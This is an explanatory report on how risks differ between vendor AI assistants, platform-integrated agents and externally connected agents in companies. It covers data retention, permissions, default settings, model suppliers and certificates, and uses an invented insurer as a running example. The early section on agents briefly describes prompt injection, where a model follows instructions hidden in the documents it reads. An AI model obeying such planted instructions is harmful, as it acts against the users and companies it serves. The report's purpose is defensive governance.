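# How risks differ between vendor AI assistants, platform agents and custom agents in companies

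## Three kinds of workplace AI and what each can reach

Companies use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, in three main ways. They use assistants that a vendor has built into software they already pay for, such as a button in a word processor that shortens a paragraph. They run AI agents inside a business platform that holds their own records, such as a customer database. And they run agents, often built in-house, that can reach systems beyond that platform, such as the web, an email account or a supplier's ordering service. Many companies use all three at once, sometimes under a single brand name.

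The risks depend on the systems around the AI. If an assistant invents a delivery date and shows it to an employee, the employee may notice the error. If the same AI can write to the order system, it can enter the invented date in the order, and the customer may get an email about it before anyone notices.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on conversations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups about their use of agents. In mid-2026, these firms mostly used internal productivity agents, whose output a person can review or a program can check, and narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. The findings cover a selection of firms at one point in time and are not from a survey. The report also notes, importantly for ordinary companies, that suppliers are embedding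 agent functions in everyday office suites, which puts agents in front of non-technical staff by default.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Besides what it learned in training, it works from its input, which consists of the vendor's standing instructions, the user's question, and any documents the surrounding software has added. The model returns text and cannot open a file or send a message by itself.

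A model cannot by itself show a passage to one user and withhold it from another. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a customer guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that models do not apply access controls to training data or to data in the input. A database can restrict a record to certain users, but with a model, the permission check has to happen before the software adds the passage to the input.

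Companies usually give a model access to their data through retrieval. When an employee asks about the excess on flood claims, for example, the software searches the company's files, picks a few passages and adds them to the input with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The files stay where they are, and the model is not trained on them.

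A tool call lets a model take actions through other software. The developer describes the available actions to the model, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. When the model's output names one of these actions and fills in the details, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. Reid and colleagues call this software the harness; the scaffold is the additional software that gives access to particular tools and services. Whoever controls the harness decides whether it includes an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts.

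With tools, the system can run a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent arranging a meeting might read two calendars, find no common hour, try the following week and draft an invitation, without anyone having written out those steps beforehand. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it runs such a loop. Others use the word more loosely. Deloitte's guide for buyers, *Navigating the different AI assistant and agents*, gives note-taking in online meetings as an example of what an agent does, although a note-taker may never act on anything.

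A connector is software that lets an agent read from or act in another system, such as a sales database or a project tracker. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data sources. An outside service that supports MCP runs a server. The agent can request a list of the server's tools and then call them.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in the material it reads that no authorised person gave. This can happen because instructions and documents arrive in the same input, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Vendors acknowledge the problem in their help pages. Microsoft, for example, warns users of the personal edition of its agent that the AI may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions".

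### Sorting deployments by reach

The reach of a deployment is everything it can read, change or send to. Workplace AI falls into three kinds according to its reach. A vendor assistant is an AI feature in purchased software that works on what the user gives it and takes no action in other systems. A platform-integrated agent reads, and sometimes changes, the company's own data inside one vendor's platform. An externally connected agent can call tools outside the platform it runs on, such as the web, email, outside services or code execution.

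| Kind | Can read | Can change | Can send to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor assistant | What the user types, uploads or has open | Nothing until the user saves or pastes the result | The vendor's own service |
| Platform-integrated agent | Company files and records in one platform, within the permissions it runs on | In some products, records and files in that platform | Colleagues and systems inside the platform |
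| Externally connected agent | The web, mailboxes and outside services, often as well as company data | Bookings, orders, code and records in other systems | Anyone its tools can address |

A custom agent is one that the company designs or assembles itself. The table leaves out the term because it describes who made the agent. Custom agents often have outside connections, which are often the reason companies build them. But a custom agent that only searches the staff handbook has less reach than a bought one that can email customers.

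The more an AI system can reach, the more ways it can fail. With a vendor assistant, the main risks are that someone relies on wrong output or types confidential text into the vendor's service. Access to company data adds the risk from every existing mistake in file permissions. Outside connections add an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the company's control, and often bring in text from strangers during the same task.

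### How one office suite crosses the lines

Microsoft 365 includes Word, Excel, Outlook email, Teams chat and meetings, and file storage in OneDrive and SharePoint. Copilot is the brand name for the AI across all of them, and it can be any of the three kinds depending on settings.

A company with an eligible subscription and no extra licence gets Copilot Chat. Its answers draw on the web and not on the company's files, but Microsoft lists three ways company content can still get in. An employee can paste or upload it, open the chat beside a document or email so that Copilot works with whatever is open, or call up a pay-as-you-go agent that has access to company content. Pasted text and open documents fit the definition of a vendor assistant, but the pay-as-you-go agent does not, even though staff reach it from the same chat. Web search also gives the chat a little outside reach, since pages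 written by strangers enter the input and search terms go out.

File access comes with a paid licence that an administrator assigns to individual employees. According to Microsoft, the licence extends Copilot's reach from uploaded files to meetings, emails, chats, files and more. This makes it a platform-integrated agent. Copilot may use only what the employee already has permission to see. Microsoft states that Copilot will leave out a page on another team's site if the employee cannot open it. The licence does not change the employee's permissions, but a single question can now search everything they cover, including folders the employee had forgotten or never knew about.

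Some connectors become available to staff without an administrator having to turn them on. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* describes connectors that query outside services live through MCP, including the sales platform HubSpot, the note-taking service Notion, Google Calendar and the credit-rating firm Moody's. Microsoft turns these on by default. For the first seven calendar days, only administrators can use a new connector. If they do nothing, staff then get it too. The connectors can only read data, each employee signs in with their own account, and no outside data is stored in Microsoft's index. Administrators can also limit a connector to certain groups or switch all of them off, which means future ones arrive switched off too. Still, a company can gain access to outside services by leaving a setting unchanged, and a process that waits for someone to request a new connection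 will miss this. Microsoft says companies can also use MCP to add their own connectors for internal systems.

Cowork is the part of the suite that takes actions. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, it can send email, schedule meetings, post in Teams, and create and edit files, and staff can set it to run tasks on a schedule. It cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint, open files on the employee's own disk, or read encrypted files. It pauses before a sensitive action and shows a preview for approval. Because Cowork can send email, it has an outbound channel and is therefore an externally connected agent even before anyone installs a connector.

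Microsoft says administrators must enable usage-based billing before staff can use Cowork. Separate settings then cover models, plugins and browser use. When browser use is on, Cowork works in the employee's own browser with their existing sign-ins, so it can reach any site where they are logged in unless the company's browsing rules block it. Plugins are packages of connectors and written instructions that extend Cowork to outside products such as Atlassian's and monday.com's. Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Cowork (Frontier)*, a guide to the preview version, says administrators can open each plugin to all users, open it to chosen groups, or block it. Plugins that an administrator deploys appear in staff accounts automatically. If a plugin names an MCP server, the administrator approves only the package, and Cowork fetches the list of available tools from the outside server at run time.

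Copilot's parts have been harder to tell apart since November 2026. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) announced the general release of Home, a starting page that joins Chat and Cowork. Microsoft's *Home* (2026) describes a single prompt box where Copilot may recommend switching from Chat to Cowork for complex work. If the employee agrees, the prompt and relevant chat context move to Cowork, so text the employee pasted into Chat for a summary can become input to a system that sends email. Microsoft is also giving early-access customers Autopilot, an agent with its own identity and memory that works in the background.

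Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork. This is the vendor's own figure, and it counts companies rather than employees. A company policy that reads only "Copilot is approved" doesn't specify what is approved. The entry in the company's register needs to list the licence, which connectors are on, who, if anyone, can use Cowork, and whether Cowork may use the browser.

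### An insurer with three deployments

An invented insurer with 2,000 staff can serve as the running example. It has three deployments.

- Deployment A is a writing and meeting assistant that came with bought software. It works on text that staff paste in and on meetings that staff ask it to summarise. It has no access to company files and no tools.
- Deployment B is an agent in the insurer's customer-records platform. When a customer writes in, B searches the claims files and drafts a reply. A claims handler reads the draft, corrects it and sends it.
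- Deployment C is a custom agent that books repairs with outside garages. The insurer's engineers built it on a model they rent from a cloud provider. Once a handler has approved a repair, C sends the vehicle and contact details to a garage, reads the garage's answer, agrees a date and enters it in the claim. Nobody approves each booking.

A is a vendor assistant, B a platform-integrated agent and C an externally connected agent. B has no tools outside its platform, but it still reads text written by outsiders all day, because the claims files contain letters from customers, lawyers and garages. C deals with other organisations, and Reid and colleagues treat the boundary that a link crosses as the central variable for governance. The insurer can govern a link between two of its own systems by itself, but for a link with a garage it needs a contract or the terms of a shared platform. If a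 garage starts using its own agent to handle messages to its booking address, the insurer may not find out and could not inspect the agent anyway.

### Other ways of sorting

Besides reach, three other ways to sort AI systems are in use or in preparation, and each separates cases that sorting by reach groups together.

AWS sorts by how much of the model and its data the customer owns, in five scopes:

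1. A public service, such as a chat website that an employee uses for marketing ideas.
2. A business application with AI features inside it, such as scheduling software that drafts meeting agendas.
3. The customer's own application on somebody else's model.
4. An existing model that the customer refines with its own data (fine-tuning).
5. A model that the customer trains from nothing.

If one of the insurer's staff pastes a claim into a free chat website and another pastes the same claim into Deployment A, both tools reach the same data but under different terms. The provider of a public service may use what people submit to improve its models, while business contracts often offer extra protection, including ways to opt out. Comparing reach also leaves out the risk from fine-tuning. If the insurer trained a model on old claims, their contents could appear in an answer without any retrieval,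 so search permissions would not block them. AWS therefore advises customers to classify such a model at the level of the most sensitive data in its training, and to admit only users with clearance for that level. Deleting the data is also harder, because the only fully effective method, according to AWS, is to remove it from the training set and train a new version.

Where the ownership matrix falls short is action. Scope 3 covers a chatbot that answers from a product manual, and it covers Deployment C.

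AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies AI systems by agency into four scopes, using a meeting scheduler as its example. With no agency (scope 1), the system searches calendars and suggests times but cannot book. With prescribed agency (scope 2), it prepares the invitation and a person approves it. With supervised agency (scope 3), a person starts the task and the system books without further approval. With full agency (scope 4), it monitors meeting notes, finds that people agreed to meet next week, and sends the invitation unprompted. All four versions use the same calendars, so classifying them by what they can reach would hardly distinguish the last three.

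*A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, from AWS, defines autonomy as the degree to which a system decides without a person, and agency as the range of actions it has authority to take. The scale combines the two, which is convenient but obscures the difference between them, since an unattended agent can have authority to do only one trivial thing. AWS separates scope 2 from scope 3 with an easily applied test. A system belongs in scope 3 or higher if it can make any change without a person approving that specific change.

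Under this test, Cowork can move from scope 2 to scope 3 during a conversation. It asks before it sends an email, which suggests scope 2. But the approval dialog also lets the employee skip later prompts for similar actions, and Microsoft applies that choice for the rest of the conversation. Once the employee chooses this option, Cowork is in scope 3, even though its reach hasn't changed and no administrator has made a decision. The test also doesn't account for how serious an action's consequences are. If the insurer let Deployment B save its drafts to the claim record before a handler had looked at them, B would move up to scope 3 too, even though no customer had received anything.

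The weakness of read-only systems, at the bottom of the scale, is confidentiality. An agent that can search every claims file could show an employee somebody else's medical report without changing any records. AWS describes the risk of a read-only system as limited because it cannot take direct action, but that reasoning only covers damage to records.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still preparing AI versions of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. It calls these versions overlays. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (a title that follows a September 2026 order to federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence") lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, multiple agents, and the work of developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives résumé review and credit underwriting as examples of predictive systems,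 which the three kinds of workplace AI in this section leave out. A model that scores the insurer's claims for fraud may have no chat window and no tools, but it may still determine which claimants wait three months for their money.

The multi-agent category also matters, because agents that affect one another can fail in ways that none of them would alone. Microsoft says an early-access feature of Cowork already splits complex tasks among several subagents. NIST's draft approach to naming is consistent with classifying systems by what they can reach. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that NIST's concept paper classifies an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries as an agent, not an assistant.

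The insurer's deployments fall into the four schemes like this:

| Deployment | By reach | AWS, by ownership | AWS, by agency | NIST use case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, writing and meetings | Vendor assistant | Scope 2, bought application | Scope 1, none | Generative assistant |
| B, claims replies | Platform-integrated agent | Scope 2, bought application | Scope 2, prescribed | Generative assistant, close to single agent |
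| C, repair bookings | Externally connected agent | Scope 3, own application on a rented model | Scope 3, supervised | Single agent |

The ownership column groups A and B together, although one has access to a pasted paragraph and the other to the claims archive. That is the main reason to start with reach. Agency is the most useful factor to add, because it can change from one conversation to the next while everything else stays the same.

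### Whether it matters who built the agent

Obsidian Security's *Embedded Agents vs Custom-Built AI Agents* (2026) argues against treating custom agents as a separate subject. Whether an agent came with a platform or was built by the company's own engineers, it holds credentials, calls tools and acts for a user whose permissions may not match those credentials. That mismatch leads to data leaks and misuse of access. On this view, an agent's origin only changes where the company can find it. Platform agents are listed in each platform's administration pages, while custom agents are in code repositories and on developers' machines.

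The best evidence for the objection is maker mode, a configuration in which an agent on a bought platform runs with the credentials of the employee who set it up. If a manager with full access to customer records creates such an agent, a colleague with no access can get those records by asking it. The same leak would occur if an engineer gave a custom agent a service account with more access than it needed. In either case, a "read-only" label on the settings page would not help if the connector behind it used an administrator's credentials.

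Obsidian Security sells a product that covers both kinds of agent, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that one control system should govern both. Still, it is right that the harm an agent can do depends on what its credentials let it access and what its tools can do with that access. The insurer should not assume that B is safer than C just because a well-known company made B.

Beyond a fault's severity, the insurer needs to know how easily it can find and fix the fault, which depends heavily on the agent's origin. Suppose B and C both run on credentials that are too powerful. For C, the insurer's engineers can read the code, replace the service account, restrict each tool and deploy the new version that afternoon. For B, the insurer can change only the settings the platform offers. If no setting fixes the problem, it can ask the vendor and wait, or switch B off. The insurer can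 also log every step C takes, but for B it sees only what the vendor's logs record.

Obsidian Security itself provides much of the support for this reply. It says that custom agents offer code-level control, and that Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow each give administrators different controls. Its product can block an agent's actions in real time only on Claude and Microsoft Copilot. On Salesforce's Agentforce, ServiceNow's Now Assist and several other platforms, it can list agents and map their access but cannot yet block their actions. A buyer's choice of platform therefore limits which defences are available, even when the credentials are identical.

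More control over an AI tool also means more work for the company. Deloitte sorts assistants and agents by how companies obtain them. Ready-made products need little maintenance and receive the vendor's updates, but they are less flexible than custom-coded ones, which take more work on security, data governance and upkeep. Low-code tools fall between the two and let an employee assemble an agent from the vendor's parts. Responsibility is easiest to lose track of with these tools. In Cowork, for instance, staff can write their own skills, which are stored instructions for a type of task, and Microsoft does not validate them. The vendor runs the agent, but the company may have nobody responsible for reading the instructions its employees write.

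The insurer can repair C only while it employs people who understand it. If its two engineers leave, the insurer owns code that nobody can safely change, and a vendor with a support desk may seem the better choice. For each deployment, the insurer needs to know what the credentials give access to and who could revoke them outside working hours. For A and B, revoking them depends largely on the vendor.

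## What the vendor holds, decides and changes

When an employee uses a vendor assistant, text leaves the company. The vendor decides which servers handle that text, whose model writes the answer and how long a copy is kept. It can also change these arrangements during the contract. This applies to the insurer's Deployment A, the writing and meeting assistant.

### One request, from the screen to the log

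Suppose a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into an assistant and asks for a summary. The letter gives the customer's name and bank details and describes a back injury.

The vendor may receive more than the letter. Once a user turns on sharing, Gemini in Chrome, the browser version of Google's assistant, includes the current tab by default, and Google collects that page's address and content. If the handler has a claim open in that tab, Google receives the claim along with the letter.

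The text then reaches the vendor's servers. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, a prompt in Copilot Chat goes first to an orchestrator, software that coordinates between the user and the model. Microsoft processes prompts and answers inside what it calls the Microsoft 365 service boundary, where its privacy and security commitments to business customers apply.

Vendors encrypt text in transit and in storage, which protects it from someone who taps the line or steals a disk. But the model still needs readable text to write a summary. If a customer encrypts a file with Google's client-side encryption, Google's systems and employees cannot read it, so Gemini cannot use it either.

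A question that needs current information may also trigger a web search. Copilot Chat sends Bing a few words based on the prompt. These aren't linked to the user's account or company, but they can still include a claimant's name. Microsoft handles these queries under separate terms as an independent data controller, so it is itself responsible for the data and does not act on the customer's instructions. Google searches its own web index and says it redacts these queries from its search logs.

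The vendor's assistant may run on another company's model. Google uses its own models in Gemini, while Microsoft uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In June, the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) explained that OpenAI's models run inside Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, while requests to Anthropic's Claude go to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Microsoft says its Researcher agent can use two models for one request, one to write a report and another to improve it.

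After the answer appears on the handler's screen, the vendor usually keeps a copy of the exchange. The retention periods below come from the published terms of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last row, from Microsoft's consumer terms, shows what changes when an employee uses a personal account.

| Product | How long the vendor keeps chats | Training on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | As the company's retention policy sets, unless the user deletes them | Not for foundation models |
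| Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and similar | 90 days to indefinitely, as administrators choose | Not without permission |
| Gemini app, business account | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36, or turn history off | Not without permission |
| ChatGPT Business | Until the user deletes them | Not by default |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes them, or a limit of 90 days or more that the owner sets | Not by default |
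| Copilot, personal account | 18 months by default | Yes, unless the user opts out |

Even when a user turns history off in the Gemini app, Google holds new chats for up to 72 hours to run the service and process feedback.

Vendors can change what a retention rule covers. Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, reported in October that Microsoft was separating the rules for Copilot from those for Teams chats and extending the Copilot rules to its memory, the details it keeps between conversations. A company that had one rule for both products should check what its Copilot rule now covers.

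The handler and the company's own administrators, who have search and audit tools for Copilot, may be able to read the stored copy. Staff who treat the assistant as a private notebook may not realise this. Google promises no human review without the customer's permission. At OpenAI, a small group of authorised employees can open business conversations for specific reasons, according to ConductAtlas, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of company policies.

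Feedback buttons are an easily missed exception. If the handler rates a bad summary in Gemini's side panel and ticks the box to share the prompt and output, the customer's letter goes to Google as feedback. Google may keep it for up to 18 months, and says it uses feedback to fix bugs and improve products but not to train the models behind the service.

A vendor can also store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ten places where eligible customers can store content, including Japan, Australia and the UK, but customers can choose only the United States or Europe as the place where the model runs. A Japanese company can therefore keep its chats in Japan but cannot require OpenAI to process them there.

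All three vendors say they do not train their general models on business customers' content unless the customer agrees. That removes the fear that a claimant's letter might resurface in an answer to a stranger. But the vendor can still keep the letter for years, and anyone who breaks into the employee's account can read it.

### Confidential text and personal accounts

The law or the company's own contracts may forbid staff to send certain text to an outside firm, however good the firm's terms. Staff can easily break these rules by accident with a vendor assistant, because they normally use it by pasting in text, and they are usually thinking about the task when they do. A handler who wants a kinder tone in a rejection letter will probably paste the whole letter, including the medical details, when two paragraphs would have been enough.

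The problem is worse if the handler uses a personal account on a free chatbot at home, because the insurer has no contract with the provider for that account. The insurer cannot search the history, set a retention period, or close the account when the handler leaves.

*Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes uploads to ChatGPT as easy to block. That is true on the company's own network and devices, but a handler can still photograph a letter with a private phone. Buying an approved assistant can improve security by giving staff less reason to use others. This works only if the approved assistant is about as good as the free ones and staff know which account they are signed in to, which can be unclear because Microsoft's business and consumer assistants are both called Copilot.

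### Wrong answers that people act on

A wrong answer from a vendor assistant does no harm until someone uses it, which is less likely when the reader can easily compare the answer with its source. A handler who asks for a shorter version of a paragraph has the original on the screen and will probably notice a missing "not". But someone who gets a five-bullet summary of an hour-long recording is unlikely to listen to it again to check the summary.

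Suppose the insurer's claims team discusses whether to waive the excess on a flood claim and decides to ask the legal department first. Deployment A's summary reads "agreed to waive the excess". A colleague who missed the meeting relies on the summary and writes to tell the customer that the excess is waived. Although the assistant took no action in any system, the customer now has a written promise. Once someone pastes the summary into the claim file, nothing marks it as AI output, so the next reader will take it for the minutes.

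Checking a summary in full takes about as long as reading the source, so telling staff to check everything is weak protection. A rule that they find the relevant passage in the transcript before acting on a summary that mentions money, a deadline or a promise is easier to follow.

### When the vendor changes a default or a supplier

Claude's place in Copilot shows how a vendor can change both its terms and its default settings. In September 2025 Claude was optional, and Anthropic's own terms applied to it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros warned that Microsoft's commitments on data location, auditing and copyright did not cover its use. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, an outside firm that handles customer data under Microsoft's contract and oversight, and extended its own customer terms to Claude. This improved the contract for customers, but Microsoft also switched Claude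 on by default for most commercial customers, so those who did not want it had to opt out.

Claude stayed off by default for customers in the UK, the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA, which includes Norway and Switzerland). In March Microsoft began treating new customers in these regions differently. According to Microsoft's guidance, a separate setting for Claude in its Office apps is on by default for those who joined after 25 March 2026.

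On 5 November 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced that Microsoft would process Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers within the region by the end of the year. It said Claude was off by default there. Nine days later, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that Microsoft would switch Claude on for these customers on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled it.

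On 9 December, Claude will stay off at a German company whose administrator chose "off", but will come on at one where it is off today only because nobody has opened the settings page. The second company also has reason to check where processing takes place that day, because Microsoft has promised the regional arrangement by the end of December, not specifically by the 9th.

UK customers get the same change of default, but without the regional processing. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will process their data in the United States. Microsoft is also retiring the option to allow Claude only in the Office apps, which some customers may have chosen as a compromise. Customers will still be able to allow Claude for all users, no users, or specific users or groups.

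Copilot offers some models under Microsoft's terms and others outside them. Lamanna argues for offering several suppliers because the best model for a task can change and one set of commitments covers them all, but those commitments cover only the models under Microsoft's terms. Claude Fable 5, a more advanced model, is available in Copilot only under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic stores the data, mostly for up to 30 days according to Constantin, and Microsoft says that it does not control how the provider of such a model stores and processes data. Models outside Microsoft's terms are off by default everywhere, including after 9 December, and an administrator who turns one on because it writes better also changes which contract applies to the text.

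A new model also changes the answers. If the insurer tested A's meeting summaries in spring and the vendor replaced the model in autumn, the test did not cover the product staff now use. The new model may be better on average but do worse on the insurer's own material, for instance by leaving out policy numbers that the old one included. Microsoft warns that preview models, which customers can try before general release, may change or disappear without notice, and advises against relying on them for regular work.

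### When an update adds powers

Some updates give an assistant access to more data. Google's Workspace Intelligence retrieves content from an employee's email, files, calendar and chats for Gemini to use in answers, but only content the employee already has permission to see. Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) notes that the supported data sources are on by default. With them on, Gemini is a platform-integrated agent, even if the company thinks of it as a writing aid.

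Administrators can turn off individual sources, but the change can take up to 48 hours to take effect. It also only stops Gemini from actively searching those sources, so Gemini can still use a file that an employee links in a prompt or has open.

Other updates let an assistant take new actions. The Gemini app can create calendar events, tasks and notes once someone connects it to an employee's Google Workspace account, though administrators can block that connection. Different terms apply when the app works with other companies' apps.

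A company's choice of model suppliers can also affect what its AI tools can do. Microsoft's Cowork, an agent that sends email and edits files, uses Anthropic's models. Turning Claude on therefore also enables the models behind Cowork, although the company must still set up usage-based billing before staff can use the agent. Microsoft warns that turning Claude off may remove features that staff rely on. Administrators need to know about both effects before changing the setting.

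### What vendors publish about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a buyer can find out from public sources about 30 prominent general-purpose agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the company behind it, its models and tools, its approval steps, how it interacts with other systems, and its safety testing. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Just under a quarter replied in some form, and only four sent substantive comments.

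No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were most common in the fields on safety and on interactions with other systems. Each product had eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, and more than half of these were blank.

| Type of product | Products | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
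| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Products made for companies had the highest share of blanks. Staufer and colleagues explain that makers of enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security, and publish little about how their agents behave. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about external testing for 23.

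Only four products had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports a system's risks and test results. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also build the underlying models. Other vendors may point to the card for the model they rent, but that card cannot cover the tools, memory and instructions they have added. The model's card comes fairly close to describing Deployment A, which has no tools, but it leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know about an agent that can change records.

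Nearly all 30 products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If a supplier has an outage or releases a version with weaker safeguards, products from many vendors can be affected at the same time. The insurer might buy A and B from different vendors to spread its risk and find that both run on the same model. One advantage of this concentration is that evaluators can focus on a small number of models. Nine of the products let customers choose between model providers.

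The index measures what companies publish, so a blank field does not show that a safeguard is missing. A vendor may test its agent thoroughly but share the results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers read sources in English and Mandarin and could have missed documents in other languages. They also left out specialised products, such as agents built only for legal analysis, and favoured large companies. Their information only runs to 31 December 2025, and vendors have since released new products and documents.

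The index included only products that could use tools and make changes by themselves. A plain assistant like A would not have qualified, so the figures provide little direct evidence about it. But they are a reason to ask A's vendor for test results before accepting an update that turns it into an agent.

### What a certificate covers

Vendors often answer questions about safety by citing certificates. Three are especially common in AI sales material, and each is based on an outside auditor's examination of how the vendor runs its business.

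A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether systems process data completely and accurately. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, the auditor might check whether the vendor closed the accounts of a sample of former employees on time.

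ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers an organisation's information security management system. The organisation has to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility and correct the faults it finds. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI, with requirements for policies, impact assessments and oversight throughout a system's life. An auditor can confirm that a vendor assesses the impact of its AI systems, but the standard sets no maximum rate of wrong answers.

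Google holds all three for Gemini and says the last one certifies that Gemini has been developed and maintained "responsibly". That claim goes further than the standard, which certifies how an organisation manages AI. These standards don't require auditors to check whether Gemini can summarise a claims meeting correctly or resist a prompt injection hidden in a customer's letter. The auditors also don't examine the insurer's own settings, so a certified product can still have the wrong data source switched on.

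A certificate also may not cover every product in a family. According to Google's guide, its SOC and ISO certificates do not extend to Gemini in Chrome or to Gemini Notebook, a tool for working with collections of documents. An employee who switches from Gemini in Docs to Notebook therefore leaves the certified service while still using a Google product under the same company account. Notebook also copies any file that a user adds from company storage, and the company's sharing and data-location settings do not apply to the copy.

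The public record may contain little about a product in the index. HubSpot, for example, lists compliance certificates for Breeze, its tool for building agents, and reports that an outside firm tested the system by trying to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no description of the test's method or results.

Certificates are still worth having because many data losses have ordinary causes that the audits behind them check for, such as an account that nobody closed or a server that nobody updated. A buyer can learn much more from a full SOC 2 report than from the badge on a website. The report describes the system the auditor examined, lists the tests that failed, and usually names the controls that the customer has to operate itself.

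### Assistant A at the insurer

With 2,000 staff, the insurer probably cannot rewrite a large vendor's contract. It can choose between products and plans, though, and the differences matter. ChatGPT Enterprise lets the owner limit how long chats remain, while on ChatGPT Business they stay until the user deletes them. Before it renews the contract for A, the insurer should have these points in writing:

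- the vendor does not train on its content without permission
- which companies supply the models, and how the vendor announces a change
- where the models run, as well as where the vendor stores the text
- how long prompts, answers and meeting transcripts remain, and who at the vendor can open them
- which of A's features the certificates cover.

If the insurer deletes A's transcripts after a week, a thief who gets into an account finds little, but nobody can reconstruct how the flood customer got that promise. The insurer should keep A's records long enough for a typical complaint to arrive. It may be better not to transcribe meetings about disputed claims or staff illness.

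Choosing a setting explicitly is safer than leaving the default, even where the two are currently the same, because a vendor may treat an untouched setting as consent. If the insurer does not want a second model supplier, its administrator should select "off". Preview models and models whose provider keeps the data should stay off unless someone has read the separate terms. The administrator should also turn off connections to company files, since A does not need them.

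Somebody then has to watch for changes. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and lets customers subscribe to updates, and other vendors announce changes in administrators' message feeds. These messages help only if a named person reads them and has the authority to act before the deadline. EU customers who first heard of the December change from Topedia Blog had 25 days to act.

The insurer can check A's quality with a small test of its own. It could keep 20 invented letters and meeting transcripts, run them through A every quarter and after any announced change of model, and compare the results with correct summaries written by experienced handlers. Twenty cases are too few to measure how often a rare error occurs, but they would probably reveal that a new model regularly leaves out deadlines. Using invented cases avoids sending customers' data to the vendor during the test.

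The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), had already assessed its use of Microsoft 365, so its draft assessment of Copilot looked only at what switching on Copilot would add. The insurer can assess updates to A in the same way. The ICO's draft ran to 169 pages, but the insurer can record in a page or two how each update changes what text leaves the insurer, which companies receive it and what actions A can take. If an update lets A search the claims archive, the insurer should treat it as a new deployment and check who can open which files before any handler uses it.

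## How access to company data exposes old permission errors

An AI system that searches a company's files relies on the permissions those files already have. Employees may have set them years ago, when colleagues had to browse through folders to find a file. Some permissions were wrong from the start, but nobody noticed because nobody came across the files.

The insurer's Deployment B, which searches the claims files and drafts replies, depends on permissions like these. Microsoft's Copilot searches company data in much the same way, and Microsoft has published the steps it follows.

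### From the file to the answer

For each company that buys Copilot, Microsoft builds an index of the text files in SharePoint before anyone asks a question. It also indexes the emails and documents that each user writes or works with. The index represents text as vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A search for an email praising a supplier can therefore find one that says "amazed", and employees no longer have to guess a file's name or exact wording. Administrators cannot turn the index off, but they can exclude particular sites. New documents on shared sites enter the index once a day, so an answer may rest on last year's claims policy if the replacement was uploaded an hour earlier.

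When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the index and ranks the results, partly by how closely each text matches the question and partly by whom the employee works with. A close match can still be a bad source. For example, a rejected draft of a policy may match the question better than the final version.

The permission check comes next and limits Copilot to files the employee can already open. Even a check that works perfectly can let the wrong file through if the permission itself is wrong. In a search tool that a company builds for itself, the check may also rely on outdated permissions. Microsoft describes a design in which developers copy each document's permissions into the index along with its text, then use them to filter results when someone asks a question. If a handler leaves the claims team on Monday and the copy refreshes on Friday, the handler can still search the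 team's files until Friday. Some agents also search with access rights other than the user's.

The next check may be for a sensitivity label, a mark on a file or email, such as "Confidential", that other software can act on. A company can set a rule that keeps the content of labelled items out of Copilot's answers. The check fails if the item has no label, the company hasn't set the rule, or the software ignores it.

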